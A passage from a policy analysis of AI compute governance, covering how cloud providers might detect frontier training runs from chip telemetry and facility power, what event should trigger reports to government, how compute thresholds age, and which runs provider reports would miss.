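Newer classifiers do better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. They collected about 1,400 recordings on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing about 1% of the training and wrongly flagging about 3% of everything else. In the hypothetical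 example, a test with those error rates would flag practically all 20 frontier runs and about 30 other jobs.

The classifier was also more than 99% accurate on chip models absent from its training data, which partly reduces the concern about unfamiliar hardware. But none of the machines in the study had more than eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses thousands. Training at that scale could be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange so much data, but the study could not test this. The study also included attempts to disguise training as other work, some of which were much harder to detect.

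A provider may be able to recognise training from a chip's power draw alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of each training step was particularly easy to recognise.

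Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training in the power draw of a whole facility, which is less laborious than clamping a probe onto every chip in a large data centre. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, which takes less power, so the facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Their program follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When nobody was trying to hide the training, the program detected it in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large training run. The power meter had to take at least two readings a second.

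These results come from simulated data, because companies do not share measurements from whole facilities. They suggest, though, that a provider could reduce false flags by observing a job for longer than five minutes before deciding, which is possible because a frontier run lasts for weeks or months. When Kimpson and colleagues combined all the periods in a day, they had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, the 980 other jobs in the hypothetical example would produce one or two false flags.

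Longer observation, however, only helps with random errors. The program detects a regular rhythm, which work other than training can also produce. For example, a company that uses a model to process a large batch of documents overnight may produce a similar pattern. That job could trigger an alarm every time it runs, no matter how long the provider watches.

### Reinforcement learning and serving users

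Reinforcement learning is a harder case because most of the computation is inference. The model has to attempt each task many times before the training software can reward good outputs. The chips generate these attempts, called "rollouts", in much the same way as they generate text for users.

Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated rollouts, so about four-fifths of the chips were doing inference. A classifier that examined chips one at a time could correctly label these as "inference" but miss that they were part of a training run.

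The part that a provider could miss in this way was substantial. At the same peak speed as before, the chips in the reinforcement-learning stage could have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the pre-training capacity. Both figures are upper limits, so the ratio of actual operations may have been different.

Some of the signals from 2024 are also less useful here. Beam learned partly by using software tools, and its practice environments ran on more than 20 other clusters, spread over two cloud companies and four regions. A provider that expected little outside traffic during training could easily have mistaken this for a service with users. Generation and updating also happened at the same time instead of in turns. Kimpson and colleagues did not test their method on this kind of training, which may lack the regular rhythm they looked for.

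Slow network connections are not a reliable sign of inference either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting the traffic in and out of small groups of chips (for example, 128) so that the connection is fast enough to deliver a model's answers but too slow for the constant exchange of data that ordinary training requires. Generating rollouts requires much less exchange. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates them on spare chips borrowed from a company's user-facing service, which may be in a separate data centre with a slower connection. The limit would have to be very tight to prevent chips from being used this way, and the same group could serve users one hour and help train a model the next.

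A provider might still be able to detect differences between reinforcement learning and serving users. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users send requests whenever they like, while the training system decides when to start rollouts. A model in training also keeps changing, while one that serves users usually stays the same over many requests. In Beam's case, the generating chips regularly paused to fetch new weights from the chips updating them. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so a full copy is hundreds of gigabytes. Repeated transfers of this size, from one group of chips to many others, should be noticeable in network data. But none of the three detection studies from 2026 tested whether a classifier could use these transfers to recognise reinforcement learning.

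A provider can question its customers as well as use a classifier to identify frontier training. Under the process that Heim and colleagues outline, it would first use cluster size to pick out the few customers that could be training a frontier model. It would then ask them what they were doing, compare their answers with its technical data and follow up on any discrepancies. This seems more practical than automatic flagging, since a false alarm leads to a phone call rather than a report. But it depends on customers answering honestly, or at least giving false answers that are hard to reconcile with the data.

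### Abilities, data and purpose

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a large training run was taking place, not what the model could do. The developer itself has to run tests to find that out, and the provider normally has no right to use the model or copy its weights.

The provider also can't tell what data the model is trained on, so it would have had trouble knowing when the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order applied. About 100 H100s could reach that threshold, 10²³ operations, in five weeks at 34% utilisation, and a provider could hardly have assumed that every customer of that size might be training a biological model.

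Confidential computing might let customers prove such facts without handing over their code or data. It relies on a protected area in a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and confirm which program was running. If the customer and the provider have agreed on that program in advance, the provider can also trust its output. The program might report how many operations a training run used, whether the run included a certain dataset, or how the model scored on a safety test.

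Nvidia's H100 and some Intel and AMD server processors already support confidential computing, and cloud companies increasingly offer it to customers who want to keep their data private. Its use for proving facts about frontier training runs is much less developed. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully tested such techniques in production, and that researchers had explored them less for training than for audits of finished models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that hardware-backed measurements would give more confidence that a report came from the chips it describes.

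In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that security features inside chips could eventually reveal more about how the chips are used than any other method they consider. But they list serious obstacles. Researchers still need a dependable way to verify what code a cluster ran when its operator may be trying to hide it, and companies might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Their paper is about agreements between rival countries, which might not trust an American chip company. A US agency checking on a US developer could probably accept weaker guarantees, so the technology might be useful in the US well before it could support a treaty.

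A model's purpose is harder to prove than its data or test results. The same model can help a researcher design a vaccine and someone else design a weapon, and a developer may change its plans after training. A provider can ask what the model is for and record the answer, but it cannot confirm the answer from its own data or a chip's signature.

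## What should trigger a report, and how much warning would it give?

A compute provider learns about a training run gradually, so a reporting rule has to specify which event makes a report due. The event could be the customer signing for a large cluster, the provider delivering it, the start of training, the run passing a set number of operations, or the end of training. A report triggered by the contract could arrive more than a year before anyone uses the model, but one triggered by the end of training may arrive after the developer's own staff have started using it.

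### Internal use before release

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Part of this time goes to safety tests. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that if a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, its developer may prefer to keep it for internal use rather than sell the same advantage to competitors.

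The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could start using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic first reviewed that version's behaviour for 24 hours, in case it damaged the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work.

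A rule that set the reporting deadline by counting back from general release would have set no deadline, because Anthropic decided against a general release. A report at the end of training would probably have come after internal use began, since staff started with an early version. An agency that wanted to examine the model before staff used it would have needed to know about it before the 24-hour review.

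The gap between training and release can also be short. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. In late March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had completed a stage of work on a model codenamed Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* calls this stage pre-training, while Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* calls it "initial development", which could include some post-training. OpenAI released the model as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A report at the end of pre-training would therefore have given about a month's warning before release, and an unknown amount before internal use.

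*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has since promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. An agency that learned of the model at the start of that wait would have a little time before this kind of internal use. But the promise is voluntary and covers only one company.

### How much warning each event would give

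The contract gives the most warning if the customer signs before the data centre exists. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The fastest builders need less time. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to the gigawatt scale within 12 months. A provider that reported such a contract could tell the government about the customer a year or more before training began. If the customer rents chips that are already running, the contract may come only days or weeks before training.

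Delivery is hard to date because large clusters arrive in stages. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Fairwater, a Microsoft data centre, would start operating in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027. A rule based on delivery would have to specify whether the report is due for the first phase or only when the installed chips pass a certain total speed. Once the chips are in place, training can begin quickly. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter and so a fairly weak source, reports that xAI started training 19 days after installing its racks. At that pace, a report triggered by delivery would come less than three weeks before one triggered by the start of training.

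A report made when training starts gives more warning if the run is longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because beyond that a developer that waited for better chips and methods could overtake one that started earlier. If the trend continued, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027.

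A training run on a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which BIS wanted clusters reported, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. This assumes 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. The same run would reach 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in just under three days. The largest known AI site as of May 2026, with a capacity equal to about 760,000 H100s, could reach 10²⁶ in about four days if a single run used all of it.

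The table shows the results of applying the same method to three hypothetical runs, assuming that training starts 19 days after delivery and that the staff begin using the model on the day training ends.

| Event that triggers the report | 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a cluster at the BIS limit | Just over 10²⁶ operations on the same cluster | 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a site of 760,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
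| Delivery of the cluster | 164 days before internal use | 48 days | 38 days |
| Start of training | 145 days | 29 days | 19 days |
| Run passes 10²⁶ operations | 116 days | 0 days | 15 days |
| End of training | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |

Each figure would be 42 days longer if counted to the announcement, assuming a gap like that of Mythos Preview. The run in the first column is the size of Grok 4's, and its length is closest to the months that frontier training has usually taken. The third column shows how a developer could reduce the government's warning by using more chips at once, though in practice it also needs those chips to serve users and run experiments.

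Reporting a run when it passes the threshold gives more warning for larger runs. If a run proceeds at a constant speed, the fraction of its length that has elapsed when it passes the threshold equals the threshold divided by the run's total operations. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ passes it a fifth of the way through, but a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ passes it with only 9% left. This suits a government that cares most about the largest runs. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would give more warning, making the larger run reportable after 2% of its length.

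### What a quarterly deadline does to early warning

A trigger gives early warning only if the report is due soon afterwards. In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly notices, due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, that would cover plans for the following six months. BIS said in the Federal Register that the quarterly schedule would keep its information timely while sparing companies some effort.

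Suppose a developer trains a model on a cluster at the BIS limit from 20 April to 19 May, just long enough to pass 10²⁶ operations. The timing of the notice depends on whether the developer decided on the run by 15 April or a day later.

| | Decision by 15 April | Decision on 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| First notice due | 15 April, five days before training starts | 15 July, 57 days after training ends |
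| Answers due, if BIS sends its questions the same day | 15 May, four days before training ends | 14 August, 87 days after training ends |

In the second case, the public could learn of the model before the government did. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a month after finishing its initial development. If the developer here released its model a month after training, the release would come in mid-June, almost four weeks before the notice was due. The government would probably know from a separate notice that the cluster existed, but not that it had been used for this run.

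Even the developer that decided in time would not have to give details until training was almost over. The first email only had to identify the planned activity, and the developer would provide information on security and safety tests when it answered BIS's questions. It had 30 days to answer once BIS sent the questions, but the draft set no deadline for sending them. If an answer was incomplete, the company had another 14 days to correct it. It had seven days to answer any request for clarification and could ask for more time.

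The example is extreme, because developers rarely plan a frontier run only four days in advance. If a developer planned a run at least six months ahead, its notice would come three to six months before training began. With shorter planning periods, training is more likely to start before a notice mentions the run. If decisions fall evenly throughout the year, a run planned 30 days ahead has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a notice before it starts.

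Short planning periods may become more common. GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes models as evolving through continuous, incremental updates. At that pace, a company could release two versions between notification dates. Many such updates would use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but a developer that already has chips and a base model needs much less preparation for a large run than one that still has to rent a cluster.

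Counting the deadline from the event avoids most of this problem. Under the January 2024 proposal on foreign customers, a provider had 15 days to report an agreement to train a large model. If a foreign developer had signed on 16 April and started training on 20 April, the report would have been due on 1 May, with more than half of the training still to come. BIS could have kept the quarterly notices and also required a report within a few days of any run that the last notice had left out.

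### Total operations or cluster size

A reporting threshold can be set on the total operations in a training run or on the cluster's peak speed. The total is a better indicator of what the model may be able to do, but nobody knows it for certain until training ends. The provider knows the peak speed when it signs the contract, and it doesn't change with how the customer uses the chips.

Egan and Heim preferred a threshold based on total operations, partly because providers can calculate the total from their billing records. They noted that many contracts specify the total amount of compute at the start. Other customers add more over time, so providers would have to track those customers' usage and start customer checks before the total reached the threshold.

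BIS used both measures, but a developer could reach its limit of 10²⁶ operations on a much smaller cluster than the smallest one it wanted reported. On a cluster with half the threshold capacity, training would take about 58 days. With a tenth of that capacity, 10¹⁹ operations per second or roughly 10,000 H100s, it would take about 290 days, which is close to the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile. A rule meant to cover every cluster on which someone might sensibly perform such a run should therefore set its cluster threshold at about a tenth of the one BIS proposed.

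Even a lower limit would not cover a run that combines several small clusters. Google used multiple clusters to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Proposals differ widely on where to set thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. These four would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 1,000. Three also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, at 10²² or 10²⁵ operations, with matching cluster limits that range from 16 H100s to the equivalent of about 1,000. These proposals aim to restrict AI development, which helps explain why their cluster limits are much lower than the one BIS chose for reporting.

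### Why a fixed number goes out of date

When BIS proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in September 2024, it believed that virtually no model in use exceeded it. Five months later, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's list, which goes up to about mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI could not determine whether another 22 exceeded that level.

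No complete public count of models above these compute thresholds appears to exist for late 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

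Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a particular model is above the threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold details such as the number of parameters. Epoch AI used GPT-4.5's benchmark scores to estimate its compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be above 10²⁶. A few months later, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would put it well above 10²⁶.

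A growing number of models is less of a problem for a reporting duty than for a licence. Thirty models might come from ten companies, within the range of zero to 15 that BIS expected to cover in 2024. By the time there are 200 models, the threshold would no longer be selective enough, and officials would have to choose which reports to read closely.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the agency wants to track. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so an agency that wants to follow only the leading companies should raise the threshold at about that rate. But Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year, with a range of two to six. An agency worried about a particular dangerous ability should therefore lower the threshold.

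After two years, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ would have risen to 2.5 × 10²⁷ for the first purpose and fallen to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ for the second. No single threshold can serve both purposes, and a falling one would soon cover many ordinary customers.

### Post-training and runs below the threshold

A leading model can also take less compute to train than an older one. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, where new methods for teaching models to reason were yielding large gains.

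Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round figures. A developer that had spent about $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. A threshold anywhere between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its better successor. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers would eventually apply the new methods to larger models too.

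As post-training grows, it matters more whether a rule adds up the compute used in each stage. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is above 10²⁶, but neither stage is. BIS counted post-training as training, but its draft did not make clear whether a company had to add the two together. A provider might not be able to add them, since the stages can take place months apart or at different providers, and it may not know they belong to the same model.

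It is also unclear which chips count toward the total. During reinforcement learning for the Thomson models, 32 chips only ran another model that scored the answers. *Thomson* (2026) includes their operations in the total, following the hardware-based method in the EU's guidelines. Epoch AI raises the harder case of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. The smaller model may be above the threshold if the large model's own training counts, but far below it otherwise.

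Developers have several other ways to make a capable model without a reportable run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already pre-trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch
- letting the finished model use more compute each time it answers, which improves its results without further training.

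Developers could do any of these simply to save money, with no intention of avoiding reporting. But a published threshold also gives them a reason to stay below it. Egan and Heim point to banking, where customers began splitting up payments after banks had to report transactions above $10,000. A developer could similarly divide a project into smaller jobs. Egan and Heim suggest that providers check whether several customers are really one organisation, and that the government watch how training methods change once a rule is in force.

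### How a threshold could be updated or replaced

The simplest remedy is to let an agency change the threshold without new legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't need a full vote in Parliament. BIS intended to update its thresholds "as appropriate" but set no schedule. Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They thought it might have to fall as algorithms improved, or could rise if society became better at managing the risks.

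An agency could also set the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030, but only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A relative threshold would keep the number of reports manageable. But companies need a definite number when they sign contracts, and the size of the largest run may be secret. The agency could calculate the threshold from the confidential reports it receives and publish it once a year, although this would give competitors a hint about the leader's progress.

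Other researchers want to count the compute a model uses after training. All the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* examines use only training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. A tenfold increase in either therefore raises the score by a fixed amount, and a model with less training but more computation per answer could score the same as a larger one.

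Counting inference compute may give a better measure of what a model can do, but it is a poor trigger for early notice because nobody knows how much a model will use until people start using it. Tests of the model's abilities have the same drawback, since there has to be a model to test. Either could help officials decide which reported models need attention, but the first report still has to be based on the chips or the training run.

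### Early reports against late ones

Reports triggered by signing a compute contract would come earliest but produce the most false alarms. A customer may order 100,000 chips to serve users or run many small experiments, and one contract can cover years of work. These reports are therefore more useful for identifying which customers could train a frontier model than for predicting a particular run.

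Early reports also describe plans, which can change. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. If the BIS rule had been in force and the run was above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to include it in its notice of 15 October. That notice would have covered six months, so it would still have been correct after the delay. A report that gave a start date in November would have been wrong by more than a month. Early reports are therefore more reliable if they give a period instead of a date, and if the company has to correct them when its plans change.

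False alarms matter less if a report leads only to a question, because reports cost a provider little. They would matter more if a report could delay a customer's access to chips, because a company might then lose weeks of work to each mistake.

Waiting for the run to pass a threshold removes most of these errors but, as the hypothetical runs show, it may give no warning before the model is used internally. Reporting at the start of training is a reasonable compromise because it gives weeks or months of warning and leaves much less doubt about the customer's intentions. However, the provider has to infer the start from technical data, which is difficult when a customer already uses the same cluster for other work.

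These problems are a reason to require two reports instead of one. The provider would report the contract once a customer had access to about 10¹⁹ operations per second, and would send a short update within days of the start of a large run. The contract could require the customer to tell the provider when the run starts, so the provider would need its technical data only to check the date.

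## Which training runs would provider reports miss?

Provider reports are most useful when a developer rents its chips from another company. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train mostly on their own chips, so outside providers could not report most of their runs. Officials could also miss runs below the threshold, runs that a developer splits among several providers, and runs in countries where the rule does not apply.

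### Who trains on whose chips

The table shows whose compute the leading developers mainly used in 2026. The entries for the five American developers are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing.

| Developer | Main source of compute | Could a separate company report a run? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft (an investor), Oracle and CoreWeave | Yes |
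| Anthropic | Rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft (all investors), SpaceX (a competitor) and CoreWeave | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own | No |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly Meta's own, plus some rented from cloud companies | Only on the rented part |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's own, plus a little rented | Rarely |
| Alibaba | Probably its own | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Probably its own or its parent company's | Probably not |

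The two Chinese entries are less certain. Alibaba has little need to rent from anyone else because it is a very large cloud provider itself, one of the six that *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) surveyed. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built its own AI clusters, but there is little public information about the chips DeepSeek uses now.

These arrangements can change quickly. In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. That September it opened the first part of its own data centre, Colossus 1, and it trained its next models there. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

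A company separate from the developer could see about half of the five American developers' compute, counting all uses and not just training. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 48% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. That share would be 40% with those two companies at the low end of Epoch AI's ranges and 55% with them at the high end, leaving the other companies' figures unchanged.

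The share is much lower if it counts only providers with no stake in the customer. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, both shareholders. Without Anthropic the share falls to 28%, and Microsoft, a shareholder in OpenAI, supplied part of that. Coverage can also look worse when measured by runs instead of compute. The largest known run as of July 2026, Grok 4, took place on xAI's own machines.

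The rented share has probably risen during 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute, and Anthropic gained the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s from Colossus 1 alone, which a competitor had previously used in-house.

### When the provider and the developer are one company

To hide a training run on a rented cluster, the developer has to leave the run out of its report and the provider has to ignore its billing records when it files its own. If the developer owns the cluster, the same managers can approve both reports, so Heim and colleagues see an unusually strong incentive for false reporting in such companies.

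A reporting rule limited to outside customers would miss compute providers' own training runs. In May 2026, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at the Colossus 2 data center and would also give Anthropic access to some of its capacity (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under such a rule, SpaceX would have to report a large run by Anthropic at Colossus 2 but not its own.

The simplest remedy is to treat internal use like a sale to a customer, as Heim and colleagues do in their definition of a compute provider. Google's data-centre division, for example, would have to file the same report on Google DeepMind as on Anthropic. Officials would then get figures that outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI compute in 2025.

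The rule would also need to specify which internal work counts. Meta trains the systems that recommend posts and advertisements on thousands of chips, and some of these systems are built much like language models. If the duty covered only "frontier AI", a company could classify a borderline run as ordinary business. A duty based on the number of operations would make this harder, but officials would also receive some reports they do not need.

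Treating internal use as a sale gives officials a second statement, but not an independent one. Heim and colleagues suggest several ways to check it:

- **Inspections.** Officials could visit data centres and carry out spot checks. They would need the staff and expertise to do so, and a run that takes a month could fall between two annual visits. Inspectors would therefore have to examine stored records as well as the machines, and the company itself keeps those records.
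- **A chip registry.** If companies had to report sales and transfers of advanced chips, officials could compare a company's reports with the number of chips it owns. By Epoch AI's estimates, about three-quarters of Google's AI compute comes from chips that Google designs itself, so a registry would have to include deliveries from the manufacturer as well as ordinary sales. It would also show only what the company could have trained.
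- **Whistleblower protection.** An employee who knows that a report is false could tell the government without losing their job. But the engineers who schedule training runs may not know what their employer has reported, and a tip may come only after the run has ended.
- **Licences for providers.** A company could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips if it reported falsely. This would be a strong incentive, but it goes far beyond a duty to report and would meet much more resistance.

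Heim and colleagues compare the problem to companies running their own banks and say it needs more work. Inspections seem the most promising of these remedies for early notice, because officials can carry them out during a run. But an agency has to suspect something, or visit often, to arrive at the right time.

### Providers that have invested in their customers

A provider that owns part of its customer is in between. It keeps its own billing records and has its own lawyers, but it profits if the customer succeeds. Amazon will hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's share offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, so they have a large financial interest in Anthropic but little formal control over it.

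Amazon's financing of Anthropic is also linked to compute. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement under which Amazon would provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps that depend on compute-capacity milestones. This gives Amazon another reason to want Anthropic's expansion to go smoothly. Because of the milestones, both companies also have to document when capacity becomes available, which gives officials records to compare with a provider's report.

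Anthropic's cloud contracts make it harder for the company to punish a provider for an honest report. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner adds that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A report required by law would hardly count as a breach.

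Some providers also have a reason not to protect their customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could learn about its compute needs and use the knowledge against it. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it might gain if Anthropic avoided scrutiny, even though a delay to Anthropic might help it as a competitor. SpaceX has similarly mixed motives because it competes with Anthropic but expects Anthropic to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

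No government has required such reports, so nobody knows from experience which motive would prevail. The risk still seems smaller than with in-house compute, since a provider that filed a false report would risk penalties for the sake of a company it only partly owns. Heim and colleagues want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and they suggest that antitrust law could limit the closest partnerships. A less drastic rule would require a provider that has invested in a customer to attach that customer's contract and bills to each report.

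### Runs spread over several providers

Developers often use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic uses at least five and has built software that assigns work to the different providers' chips. If each provider counts only the compute it has supplied, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations split evenly between two providers stays below a 10²⁶ threshold at both.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training across separate sites is becoming more practical, although they expect the largest companies to keep their lead. Splitting a run across sites is less likely to hide it from reports if one provider owns them all, because that provider can add up a customer's use across its data centres. The reporting rule only has to set its threshold per customer rather than per site.

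Heim and colleagues doubted that a developer could hide a frontier run by dividing it among providers. The US threshold in 2024 was slightly above the compute used to train existing models, and they expected a new generation to need about ten times as much as the last. To keep every part below the threshold, a developer would have had to split the run among more than ten providers, each with enough chips for its part. If runs keep growing while the threshold stays the same, the number of providers needed grows too. The argument is weaker for smaller runs. Hiding a run the size of Grok 4's, about five times the 2024 threshold, would take five or six providers, and hiding one slightly above the threshold would take two.

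The argument for provider reports also depends on few companies being able to supply enough chips for a frontier training run, which is still the case. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An agency would need reports from only a few companies to cover most of the capacity that a developer could rent.

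The agency could then combine the reports without showing any provider what its competitors supply. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers exchange information with one another, but warn that this could reveal business secrets and raise antitrust problems. To combine the reports, the agency would need every provider to identify customers and their parent companies in the same way, and to report customers whose use is well below the threshold for a complete run.

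Even then, the total would be the customer's combined capacity, not the size of a run. Anthropic's providers together supply far more capacity than a frontier run needs, and most of them may not know which jobs belong to the same model. The agency would have to ask the developer how it had divided the work. Officials could use the provider reports to identify which developer to ask and to check whether its answer was plausible.

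### Landlords, chip owners and resellers

"The provider" can also be several companies that each know different things. One may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may run the machines, and a fourth may sell the capacity to the developer.

| Role | Example | What the company would know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | TeraWulf, with a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky | The tenant, the size of the site and probably its power use |
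| Chip owner | A financing company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic | The type and number of chips, and who leases them |
| Operator | Oracle, at the Abilene data centre that OpenAI uses | Which machines the customer has, for how long, and some technical data |
| Reseller | Microsoft, when it rents from smaller clouds and sells the capacity on | The final customer and its payments |

The first two examples come from capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Forkast reports that a second such arrangement, worth about $36 billion, is in preparation. Companies like this exist to hold chips and debt, so they probably have no engineers who could tell what the chips are doing.

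Legal ownership is a poor test of who should report. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. A reporting duty that applied only to the legal owner might fall on an investment company, even though Meta would run the site and train its models there.

Heim and colleagues focus on companies that both own and operate data centres, which leaves open who should report a training run when the owner and operator are different companies. The best choice is the company that assigns the machines to the developer and measures their use. The landlord, chip owner and any reseller could have a smaller duty to tell the government whom they supply. Officials could then trace the run to its developer without receiving four reports on it. The rule would have to make one company clearly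 responsible, or each might assume that another had reported.

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, and Anthropic expects the plan to make up a growing share of its investment in compute. If Anthropic decides which machines do what, its partners may know little about how the compute is used. The government could then get hardly more independent information about a rented site than about in-house compute.

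### Which governments can reach which data centres

A government can most easily enforce its rules on data centres within its borders. It can also impose duties on companies based there for what they do abroad, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that other states may contest this.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. They found such chips in 101 "cloud regions", or groups of data centres, in 30 countries. China had 27 of the regions and the United States had 22, together almost half the total. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for common kinds of training. The count left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it did not measure how many chips each region had, so it is a rough guide even to 2023.

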